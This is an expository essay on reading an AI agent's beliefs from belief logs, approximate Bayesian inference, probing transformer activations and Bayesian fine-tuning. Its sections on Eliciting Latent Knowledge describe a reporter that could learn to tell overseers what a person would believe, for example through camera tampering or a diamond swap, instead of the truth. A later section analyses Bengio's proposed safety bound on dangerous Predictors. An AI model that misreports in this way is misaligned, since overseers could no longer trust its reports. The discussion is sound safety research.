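The posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Suppose an agent begins with every possible bias equally probable and sees 20 heads in 20 flips. Its posterior concentrates near 1, and about 51% of the 20-flip sequences simulated from it are also all heads. Because the posterior adapts to whatever number of heads the agent sees, the model will hardly ever fail a check on that number. The number of switches between heads and tails is a much better test, because no bias in the agent's space can reproduce the pattern.

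Blei briefly answers this and related complaints by recommending that analysts test the model on data held back from the fitting, look at graphs instead of relying on $p$, and avoid using these checks for hard decisions such as whether to launch a rocket. Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, questions the aim of rejecting true models at some fixed rate. In his view, the statistician already knows that the model is wrong and uses the check to explore how it differs from the data. This is a good answer for someone who is about to improve the model, but it is less helpful to an auditor who must accept or reject an agent's conclusions and needs to know how often the check raises false alarms.

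A step-by-step log avoids much of the problem. The agent makes each forecast before it sees the outcome, so its running surprise shows how well the model predicts data it has not yet used. But an observer who decides to count switches after noticing the pattern has used the data to choose the test. The observer can correct for this by counting switches again in the next 20 flips. A fair coin would switch on all 20 about one time in a million.

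### Automated checks on 200 faulty models

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how well automated checks detect false models. They built 200 faulty statistical programs covering 14 types of error, such as ignoring a relevant variable or underestimating how often extreme values occur. Each faulty program ran normally. Each also had a correct counterpart, which let them count false alarms as well.

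| Check | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs and returns numbers in the right format | 0% | 0% |
| Self-consistency on simulated data | 5% | 5% |
| Signs of trouble in the computation | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Surprise on held-out data, compared with the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| The last three together | 88% | 2% |

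The self-consistency check draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates data from it, and tests whether the program's posterior gives that hypothesis the right probability. The check does not use the real data, so a coherent but false model passes.

The 88% figure applies only when the observer already has the correct program to use as a standard for surprise. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with the best model from a small automated search, the detection rate was 78%. Some programs wrongly assumed that successive observations were independent. Autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each observation depends on earlier ones, revealed this error. For one type of error, the checks caught only 26% of cases because the faulty model reproduced the features they measured. No predictive check can distinguish two models that make the same predictions but describe different causes.

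Another complaint is that a failed posterior predictive check can leave the statistician with little guidance on how to build a better model, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes. Xu and colleagues tested this on 98 misspecified programs that seven language models had written from plain descriptions of a task. The language models repaired 84% of the programs when told which features of the data their program failed to reproduce, 46% when told only that something might be wrong, and 36% when told that the program had passed its ordinary software tests.

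## Hypothesis spaces too large to compute or to read

The coin agent's beliefs fit in three columns, and anyone can check them with a pocket calculator. Most agents would need far more columns. Suppose an agent sees objects that differ in $n$ yes-or-no features, such as being red or being large, and wants to learn which kinds of object belong to some category. There are $2^n$ kinds. A concept assigns a yes or no to each kind, so there are $2^{(2^n)}$ possible concepts.

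| Features | Kinds of object | Possible concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 18 billion billion |

With five features, someone who read one probability per second would need 136 years to get through a single row of the log.

An agent that starts with all concepts equally probable does not need to store a probability for each one. After any set of examples, the concepts that fit are still equally probable and the rest have probability zero, so the examples are enough to describe the whole posterior. But this agent learns nothing about kinds of object it has not seen. After it has seen 31 of the 32 kinds, two concepts remain, one for each answer about the last kind, and its forecast for that kind is still 50%. To generalise, the agent needs a prior that favours some concepts over others, and its posterior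 then rarely has such a short description.

### The cost of exact inference

Many hypotheses concern several variables at once, such as which of a machine's parts are faulty. A Bayesian network compactly represents the probabilities in such cases. It is a diagram with arrows between variables, plus a table for each variable that lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion joint combinations, but if at most three arrows point to each variable, the tables need no more than 240 numbers.

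A network can be easy to write down but hard to compute with. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the example of wet grass. An agent may know how likely the grass is to be wet when it rains. To work out how likely it is to have rained when the grass is wet, the agent also has to consider other causes, such as snow and sprinklers, in every combination. With 40 possible causes, each present or absent, there are about a trillion combinations.

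Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of search problems with no known fast general method. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network, although some types of network are much easier. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) proves that finding only the single most probable combination of values is also NP-hard, even for several restricted shapes of network.

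### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every possible computer program. Each program is a hypothesis that prints a sequence of observations, and a program $p$ with a length of $\ell(p)$ bits has a weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. The marginal likelihood of the observations $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

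$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x \dots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

No computer can calculate this sum in general, because some programs run forever without printing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. An agent could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints $x$. The total would rise towards the right value, but the agent would never know how much was missing, because a short program that has printed nothing for a year might still print $x$ later.

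If it did, the agent's log would show the program's probability rising from zero, which Bayes' rule never allows, and doing so without a new observation.

A theory's weight also depends on the choice of programming language. If a theory takes ten more bits to write in one language than in another, its weight in the first is 1/1,024 of its weight in the second. Bengio and colleagues, who favour a prior of this kind, call the choice of language an important question.

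### How approximations distort a log

Agents with many hypotheses have to approximate, and the errors in the log depend on the method.

Some agents keep a small sample of hypotheses, called particles, and treat a hypothesis's share of the sample as its probability. Suppose a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.05 and the agent draws 25 particles independently. The chance that the sample misses this hypothesis is $0.95^{25}$, or 28%. Its logged probability is then zero, just as if the evidence had refuted it, and later evidence cannot raise that probability unless the agent can propose new hypotheses. If the hypothesis stays in the sample, it might go from one particle to two by chance, and an observer would conclude that the latest observation had doubled its probability.

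These accidents can add up. Suppose two hypotheses each have about half of the 25 particles, and the agent redraws the sample after every observation, although the observations favour neither. On average, one hypothesis will have all 25 particles after about 35 rounds. Augenblick and Rabin's test of movement against uncertainty would not detect this, because each random change averages zero, so the recorded beliefs are a martingale. Systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly along the list of weights, reduces the problem. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.05 then always keeps one or two of the 25 particles, but one with a weight of 0.01 still disappears three times out of four.

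Variational inference replaces the posterior with the best match from a simpler set of distributions. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025) explain in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* that this makes the calculation feasible when exact Bayesian inference is not. A common choice is a factorised approximation, which treats the unknown quantities as independent.

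For example, an agent weighs two objects on a scale that may read too high or too low. The same error affects both readings, so if one estimate is too high, the other probably is too. Suppose each weight has a bell-shaped distribution with a variance of 1 in the exact posterior, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The standard factorised approximation gives each weight a variance of only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is the variance the agent would have for one weight if it knew the other exactly. The approximation is too narrow because the method heavily penalises it for putting probability where the exact posterior has almost none. According to the exact posterior, each 95% interval in the log has only a 61% chance of containing the true weight.

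The log can also make the agent look too uncertain. For the difference between the two objects' weights, where the scale's error cancels, the log implies a variance of 0.38, but the exact variance is 0.2. The log implies the same 0.38 for their total weight, where the exact variance is 3.8, so there it makes the agent look too certain.

Other agents use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the hypothesis space in small steps. At each step, the agent compares its current hypothesis with a neighbouring one. It always moves if the neighbour is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by that of the current hypothesis. The marginal likelihood cancels from this ratio, so the agent never has to calculate it. In the long run, the agent spends time on each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability.

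However, a chain may have to run for a very long time. Suppose two regions of the space each contain half the probability, and the hypotheses between them are a million times less probable. A chain that starts in one region has less than a 10% chance of even stepping out of it in 100,000 steps. The log will usually show 100% for the starting region and zero for the other. Running chains from several starting points can expose the error, but only if at least one starts in the other region.

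An agent can also train a neural network to output posterior probabilities directly, which is called amortised inference because most of the computation happens once, during training. The agent's log then contains the network's mistakes in the same format as its beliefs. If the network gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that a certain 12-digit number is prime, the 0.6 reflects only a lack of calculation, since the axioms of probability require 0 or 1. A 0.6 for heads on the next coin flip may instead reflect a lack of evidence. Bengio and colleagues call the uncertainty in the prime-number case "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it without new data.

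They also explain how limited computation can change which theory an agent favours. If a theory's predictions take a lot of computation, a rough calculation will tend to underestimate the probability of the data under that theory. Quantum physics applies to large molecules, but the calculations are so hard that an agent with limited computation would give more weight to the approximate rules of chemistry. Its log would show the evidence favouring chemistry, although the exact likelihoods might favour quantum physics.

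### An agent with 25 rules

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tests an agent that keeps its hypotheses in English. The agent plays a computer version of Zendo, a game in which players try to discover a secret rule about arrangements of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids, such as "odd number of pieces". It starts with one scene that follows the rule and one that does not. On each turn it designs a new scene, predicts whether the scene follows the rule, and learns the answer. After a correct prediction it may guess the rule, and if the guess is wrong, it receives a counterexample. The agent loses if it reaches 30 examples without guessing the rule.

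There are about $10^{18}$ possible scenes, so no agent could consider every way of dividing them into those that follow the rule and those that do not. The Bayesian agent keeps 25 rules. At the start, a language model is given the scene that follows the secret rule and suggests five candidates for each of seven aspects, including colour, shape and which pieces touch. The agent translates each candidate into a program and runs it on the scenes. A rule gains weight when its program gives the right answer and loses weight otherwise, but one wrong answer does not eliminate it. The agent then chooses 25 rules by systematic resampling. It prompts the language model to revise the worst rules using the latest scene, and keeps only the revisions that score better. Its guess is the rule with the most copies.

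This makes a missing rule hard to interpret. The evidence may have lowered its weight, resampling may have dropped it, or, as is the case for most missing rules, the language model may never have suggested it. A rule's share of the 25 places is also not quite its posterior probability, because a sampler that targeted the exact posterior would sometimes have to keep a revision that scored worse.

The researchers tested the agent with four language models on 28 secret rules. It won only 14% to 27% of its games, although it correctly predicted the answers to 76% to 81% of its scenes. People who played six of the games won 73% of them but correctly predicted the answers to only 54% of their scenes. One likely reason is that players design the scenes themselves. If the plausible rules disagree about a scene, its answer is hard to predict but very informative.

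The agent learned little from the scenes it chose. In a version of the game with written descriptions instead of pictures, over a quarter of its scenes exactly repeated earlier ones. Its scenes provided less than 0.2 bits of information on average, compared with 0.39 bits for random scenes, with the only language model for which the main results report this measure. The agent picks the most informative of ten candidate scenes, but it judges them by its own 25 rules. The researchers measured information with a separate list of up to 20 probable rules that fit all the examples so far. If the agent's 25 rules agree about a scene, the agent rates it as uninformative even when it would divide the rules on the researchers' list.

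In this game, a single counterexample proves a rule false. For most of the play, the rules the agent guessed fitted, on average, fewer than 80% of the examples it had already seen. A rule can therefore have the largest share in this agent's log even though the agent has already seen counterexamples to it.

### Relations that separate probabilities hide

If the full posterior is too long to read, a log could record a separate probability for each statement (its marginal probability). This loses any connections between the statements. Suppose one agent knows that two switches, A and B, are always in the same position but has no idea which, while another agent knows nothing about the switches. Both agents would record a 50% probability that A is on and a 50% probability that B is on, so a reader couldn't tell the agents apart from their logs.

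| Agent | Both on | Only A on | Only B on | Both off | Marginal for A | Marginal for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that A and B match | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knows nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two agents look equally uncertain from their marginals. When both see that A is on, the first becomes certain that B is on, while the second still gives that a probability of 0.5. Someone who read only the marginals could not have predicted this difference.

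Recording a joint distribution for every pair of statements would reveal the connection in this example. With 30 statements there are 435 pairs, which is manageable, but pairs are not always enough. Suppose switches A and B are independent, each is equally likely to be on or off, and a lamp lights when exactly one of them is on. Any two of A, B and the lamp are then independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

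Bayesian networks show many such connections as arrows, so they are attractive hypotheses for an agent that others need to understand. But the agent may not know which network is right, and arrows can connect ten variables in about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ ways without forming a loop. Da Costa (2024), in *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents*, proposes limiting the agent to sparse networks made from a few standard parts. On a pool table, for example, a ball follows one simple equation in the middle and others near the walls. A model can combine these equations with a variable that switches between them, and a person can read each part.

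Da Costa acknowledges that it is hard to find a set of models that can describe many different worlds and is still small enough to search. Earlier agents learned simplified Atari games about as efficiently as people do, but they searched for programs in the same grammar that generated the games, and nobody has such a grammar for the real world. The limits of the proposed networks are also unknown.

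### The same hypothesis listed twice

After two heads and a tail, the coin agent's most probable hypothesis is a 0.8 chance of heads, with a posterior of 0.449, followed by the fair coin at 0.439. If someone lists the 0.8 hypothesis twice, as "heads has a chance of 0.8" and "tails has a chance of 0.2", and divides its prior equally between the two, each version has a posterior of about 0.225. The fair coin is then at the top of the log, even though the agent's forecasts are the same as before.

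If the agent instead gives all four entries the same prior, the two versions of the 0.8 hypothesis end up with a combined probability of 0.62, and the forecast for heads on the next flip rises from 0.60 to 0.66. This happens because listing the hypothesis twice doubles its prior odds against each of the others.

This could easily happen to an agent whose hypotheses are written in English. Suppose nine of its 25 particles contain the rule that there are exactly two blue pieces, and the other 16 contain the rule that at least one piece is red, worded in three different ways that have six, five and five particles. If the agent guesses the most frequent wording, it will choose the blue rule, although 64% of its particles contain the red one.

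Merging duplicates is the natural solution, but no procedure can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. An observer can approximate the merging by grouping hypotheses that make the same predictions on a set of test cases and recording the total probability of each group. Two hypotheses in the same group may still make different predictions on an untested case.

Some hypotheses differ in meaning even though no observation could distinguish them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) mentions two causal models of an object's mass, one in which its mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which the reverse is true. The odds between two such models always stay at their prior value.

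### What a label refers to

So far we have assumed that the reader understands each hypothesis correctly. The ZendoWorld researchers had to check this by hand and found cases where a player guessed the rule correctly in English but the system translated the guess into the wrong program. They could spot the errors because they knew the secret rules.

The problem is harder when the reader cannot check the answer. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a planner that uses a model's predictions of what cameras will show to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions might produce a good picture by tampering with the camera. The model may contain the information that the camera is unreliable even though its predicted images look fine, and the difficulty is extracting that information.

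Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu analysed this problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a diamond in a vault and a predictor that works like a huge Bayesian network. A person watching the vault on camera has a smaller network of her own, with a variable for whether the diamond is there. To connect the two networks, researchers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, using examples where the person is confident of the answer.

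The reporter might learn to translate, by finding the variables in the predictor's network that represent the diamond and reporting their values. It might instead learn to simulate the person, by working out what she would conclude from the images. If she is right about every training example, the two kinds of reporter give identical answers on all of them. Their answers differ when a thief replaces the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera.

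The same argument applies to a column in a belief log labeled "the diamond is in the vault". The variable behind it might track whether the diamond is there or whether a person would believe it is. Every example that the person judges correctly has the same likelihood under both readings, so no number of such examples changes the odds between them. The column could record the agent's probabilities accurately and still mislead readers who take the label at its word.

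### Scientist AI

An observer can still examine the hypotheses that an agent writes down. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories about causes and effects and weight them by posterior probability. Its inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories.

Their argument for readable theories is that the rules of a system are often much simpler than their consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but strong play requires a large neural network. The laws of physics are also short, but working out what they imply about a molecule can take a huge amount of computation. Since the prior gives short theories more probability, the world model should tend to break a complicated subject into many simple mechanisms, each with few variables, as scientists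 do.

Safety is another reason to keep several theories. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, the system should report a substantial risk. A system that kept only the other theory might report almost none.

Bengio and colleagues suggest approximating the posterior with GFlowNets, neural networks that can generate a theory piece by piece. The network is trained to generate each theory with a probability proportional to the theory's prior multiplied by its likelihood. The training loss is zero only if this holds for every theory, in which case the network samples from the exact posterior. Like Markov chain Monte Carlo, this method avoids calculating the marginal likelihood. But researchers have so far tried such methods only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

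A GFlowNet can also miss good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare its search to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. The person can guess where mountains might be from the ones already visited, but cannot be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. Bengio and colleagues propose having the system evaluate all existing human theories, so that it does not overlook any that scientists have already thought of. It could still miss a better theory, and that theory's absence would look like a probability of zero.

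People who can read the system's theories may still not understand how it reaches its answers. A physicist who understands the equations for flowing water still judges by intuition where a stream will go, and may be unable to explain the judgment. Bengio and colleagues expect the same of the inference machine, whose quick answers will often be more precise than its explanations and will generally remain uninterpretable. They suggest that a user could keep asking for more detail about any step of an explanation. This would help a user who doubts a particular step, but each further explanation is also an output of a neural network, with errors of its own.

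### A predictor that aims at the posterior

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues develops the question-answering part of this plan. Its Predictor takes a question in ordinary language, mathematics or code and returns a probability that should approximate the Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of data. The paper treats that posterior as an ideal that is generally intractable to compute.

The most important change is that, before training, a separate process marks each record in the data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something that somebody said. For example, a claim on the Flat Earth Society's website is recorded as the fact that the society made the claim in 2025. Whether the claim is true is a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. A second component, the Explainer, suggests other unobserved statements that might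 help answer a question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and can use them to reach its answer, so the user gets a list of reasons as well as a probability.

This system would not produce a belief log like the coin agent's. The data stay fixed during training, and new observations are added only for the next training run. If someone saved the Predictor's answers at intervals during training, the probabilities would change from row to row even though the evidence had not. The formula that recovers likelihood ratios from a log would then measure training progress instead of the strength of evidence. The answers may also be inconsistent with one another, because Bengio and colleagues say that in practice the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent distribution.

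The paper's main theorem is about safety. It considers all the Predictors that training might produce and calls one dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, would raise the risk of a specified harm too far. It sorts the Predictors into bands according to how far they are from the posterior, as measured by the training loss. Then at any point during training

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R,$$

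where $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and $C$ limits how much training can increase the fraction within a band. The proof is short. Within each band the fraction is at most $C \times R$, so the average over all the bands is too.

The bound is useful only if $C \times R$ is small, which the paper argues for but does not prove. It argues that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 people only if the filter wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors could easily have a common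 cause. If a single misunderstanding about vulnerable people led to all 10,000, the fraction would be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the argument also weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

The argument for a small $C$ is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it towards dangerous answers. This seems a good reason to expect less manipulation than from a system that learns by pleasing its users, but it does not give a value for $C$. The paper says that neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that $R$ is large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not show that $R$ is small.

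The case for accuracy depends on assumptions too. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face, and prove that it will then rarely be confident when the posterior is not. They also assume that some hypothesis in the space is correct. They specify what the process for labeling facts and claims must do but give no algorithm for it. Even if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, the posterior could fail to reveal a danger because the data contained too little information about it.

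Finally, the paper assumes that with enough data and computation the Predictor will interpret statements as people intend. It argues that a statement such as "compound C has property P" has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and reports from many people. A variable with another hidden meaning would need a longer theory to explain these records, so the preference for short theories should count against it. This is a stronger reply to the problem of the diamond than trusting the label, because it uses far more evidence than one person's answers about a vault.

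But people wrote most of those records, so what a well-informed person would conclude might explain them almost as simply as the truth would. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X". These tests could reveal a confused Predictor, but one that consistently reported what a well-informed person would believe could pass them all. They concede that their approach only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the network might also contain beliefs that no statement in its language expresses.

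## Beliefs read from neural networks and written by language models

The coin agent stores its three probabilities, so an observer can copy them. A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with fixed numbers called weights. When it receives some text, it calculates a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). None of these numbers has a label like "the coin favours heads", so anyone who wants a belief log for a language model has to work out its beliefs from the activations or ask the model to write them down.

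The way language models are trained gives some reason to expect beliefs in their activations. The training penalty for each token is the negative log of the probability the model gave it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) shows that if hidden quantities drawn from a prior determine each training sequence, the Bayesian predictive distribution has the lowest possible average penalty. This is because the average penalty after any context is lowest when the forecast gives each token its true probability in that context, as the predictive distribution does. Real language models fall short of this ideal, and *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) notes that they only partly pass martingale tests. Even a perfect forecaster need not contain a posterior, since the device that looked up its coin forecasts in a printed table would also have the lowest penalty.

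### Finding a posterior in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for posteriors in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each one on sequences from a hidden Markov model, which is like a POMDP without actions or rewards. The process moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. Because the researchers had designed the process, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe about its hidden state.

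One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit for ever. An observer who knows this rule but starts watching at an unknown point has these beliefs:

| Digits seen | The fixed 0 is next | The fixed 1 is next | The random digit is next | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

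Every row has the same forecast for the next digit, but the beliefs differ, and so do the forecasts for the digit after next. That digit is certain to be 0 after "0, 1" but has a 1/4 chance of being 0 after "1, 0". A network trained to predict one digit at a time might therefore need to keep track of more than its next forecast.

To find out whether it does, Shai and colleagues use a linear probe. They run many sequences through the trained network, and for each one they record the activations $a$ and calculate the exact posterior $b$. They then use linear regression to choose a table of weights $W$ and a list of constants $c$ that make

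$$b \approx Wa + c$$

as accurate as possible on average. If the formula also works on other sequences, an observer can use it to turn activations into a belief log.

In the main experiment, the process has three hidden states, and its exact posteriors form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The probe recovered this fractal from 64 activations in the network's last layer. It worked about as well when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the probe's outputs all fell near the middle of the triangle. The probe's flexibility alone therefore does not explain the fractal.

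Another process emits two random bits followed by a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The probe failed on the last layer alone but succeeded on all the layers together. Distances between the exact posteriors explained 95% of the variation in distances between the decoded ones, while distances between next-bit forecasts explained only 31%. The last layer only has to produce the next forecast, so the network can discard other distinctions by then, and a log taken from that layer alone would have omitted them.

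Fitting the probe requires the exact posterior, so this method can show that a network tracks a hypothesis space someone has already written down, but it cannot discover an unknown one. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for most ordinary text. For a novel, it is hard even to list the hypotheses a reader should have about the narrator's honesty.

### Matching the exact answer

Agarwal and colleagues tested neural networks on tasks that the networks could not solve from memory. In one task, each sequence has its own random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one of about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible pairings. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. A transformer with 2.67 million weights made forecasts whose entropy (expected surprise) was within 0.003 bits of the correct forecasts' entropy on average.

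In a harder task, each sequence came from a new five-state hidden Markov model, whose description was given at the start of the sequence. A transformer trained on 20-step sequences had an average error of 0.000075 bits at that length and 0.029 bits at 50 steps, so the method it had learned still worked reasonably well on longer sequences.

Two very different forecasts, such as a 90% chance of heads and a 90% chance of tails, can have the same entropy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions and found a KL divergence of at most about 0.001 bits. This is strong evidence about the network's forecasts but weaker evidence about what is inside it. In the pairing task, the network never needs to evaluate $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ hypotheses, because a list of the outputs already used is enough to give the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to the relation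 between the network's inputs and outputs.

They also removed parts of the networks. In the pairing task, removing any single layer increased the error more than tenfold. A network trained on the hidden-state task without attention (the operation that combines information from different positions) in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. Such experiments show which parts a network needs, but a necessary part doesn't have to contain a belief.

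### Separate beliefs about linked questions

Networks may also simplify the exact posterior. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five hidden processes. The five symbols emitted at each step were combined into one of 432 tokens, so the separate processes were not directly visible in the data. A joint belief requires 242 numbers. If the processes are independent, five separate beliefs of two numbers each contain the same information.

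The trained network used roughly the smaller number of dimensions. About 11 accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Linear probes recovered the belief about each process.

The researchers then added noise by sometimes replacing the whole token with a random one. This links the beliefs, because either all five symbols are genuine or none is. Suppose, for example, that two light switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and a witness reports that both are on. There is an 80% chance that the witness looked and a 20% chance that the report is random. The chance that both are on is then 85%, and each of the other three combinations has a 5% chance. Taken separately, each switch has a 90% chance of being on. But if switch A turns out to be off, the witness must have been guessing, and the chance that B is on falls from 90% to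 50%.

At every noise level, the network's activations first shrank to about ten dimensions, too few to represent the links between processes. They later expanded under heavy noise, and the network's forecasts improved, but they stayed close to ten dimensions with 20% noise. An observer with five accurate probes, one per process, would see nothing wrong in either case, because the probes recover only marginal probabilities.

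### Changing a belief inside a network

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. The input determines the exact posterior, so a sufficiently flexible probe could do the Bayesian calculation itself from any activations that preserve the input. A linear probe can do much less of the calculation itself, but it still shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see how the network's output responds.

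Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, did this with 45 transformers, each with 4,051 weights. The training data were groups of three symbols, a parent and two children, in random order. The parent had one of two values with equal probability, and each child matched it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the group used. When both children came first, the network had to infer the parent from them. The researchers left these cases out of the training data for one alphabet, to test whether the network could handle them after seeing such cases only in the other two alphabets.

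With a matching probability of 0.8, one child makes the odds 4:1 for the parent value it matches. Two children that agree make the odds 16:1, and two that disagree leave them at 1:1. The networks generalised imperfectly to the withheld cases, where the average KL divergence from the exact answer was about ten times the overall average, but far below that of random guessing. When two children agreed, the forecasts moved in the right direction, but not far enough.

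The researchers found a direction in the activations that showed which parent value the children favoured. The activations took only three positions along it, one for each value and one for neither, so the position was the same after one child as after two that agreed. The difference between 4:1 odds after one child and 16:1 after two came from a later step, which divides the activations by their overall size. The activations are smaller after two children than after one, so the division amplifies the evidence more. An observer who read only the earlier direction could tell which value the network favoured, but not how strongly.

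Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the activations along this direction and watched two forecasts. If the parent has a given value with probability $P$, and each child matches it with probability $p$, then the probability that an unseen child has the same value is

$$pP + (1-p)(1-P).$$

With $p = 0.8$, for example, raising the parent's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 should raise the unseen child's from 0.5 to 0.68. The two forecasts moved together, closely following this formula. In this respect the networks resembled the coin agent, whose forecasts change when someone edits its stored posterior, rather than the device with the printed table. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results do not transfer directly to large models.

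### Bayesian teaching

Researchers can also train a large language model to imitate a Bayesian agent. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes work at Google in which a model recommends flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model chooses one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 625 possible users, or 624 without the one who has no preferences, and the researchers tested 624.

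The Bayesian Assistant, a program that keeps a posterior over the user's preferences, chose the right flight 81% of the time in the final round. Ordinary language models did much worse, and many stopped improving after one round. People improved more than most of the models but were still less accurate than the program.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) then trained models on two kinds of example. In oracle teaching, the recommended flight was always the one the user went on to choose. In Bayesian teaching, it was the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Bayesian teaching worked better, and the resulting models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time. They also improved at recommending hotels and at choosing products in an online shop, without training on either.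 The researchers conclude that language models can learn reasoning skills from examples and apply them in new domains.

The Bayesian Assistant's answers make better training data than the oracle's, even though some of them are wrong, because the model can learn how the evidence leads to them. In the first round, nobody could infer the user's preferences from the conversation, so the oracle's correct answer depends on information the model does not have. The Bayesian Assistant gives the best answer available from the evidence so far.

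Agents with different posteriors can choose the same flight. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, therefore examined the activations of models from this project, mainly versions of Gemma-2 9B. On their test, the model with Bayesian teaching agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time and the model with oracle teaching 69%. The original model agreed about one third of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

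Linear probes recovered beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, and did so more accurately for the model trained with Bayesian teaching. However, the accuracy of the decoded belief did not predict how close the model's choice probabilities were to the Bayesian Assistant's. Inserting a particular belief about the user into a model's activations could also change its recommendations. This worked best in the middle layers, but no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect.

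They found that the oracle-taught model's activations contained more information about the user than the model used in its recommendations. When they replaced its beliefs with those of the Bayesian-taught model, the oracle-taught model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant more often, but still less often than the Bayesian-taught model did. Someone who judged the two models only by their decoded beliefs would underestimate the difference between them.

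### Agents that answer against their own stated beliefs

If a model writes its beliefs down, an observer can read them without access to its activations. The ZendoWorld agent also kept its hypotheses in English, but a program calculated their weights. When a language model writes the entire belief itself, it may not use Bayes' rule at all.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied stated beliefs in tasks where a simulator could calculate the exact posterior. In a simple case, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift a cup or give its final answer. Before each action, it writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The simulator can use the rules of the game to work out which answers the evidence still allows and compare them with the agent's line.

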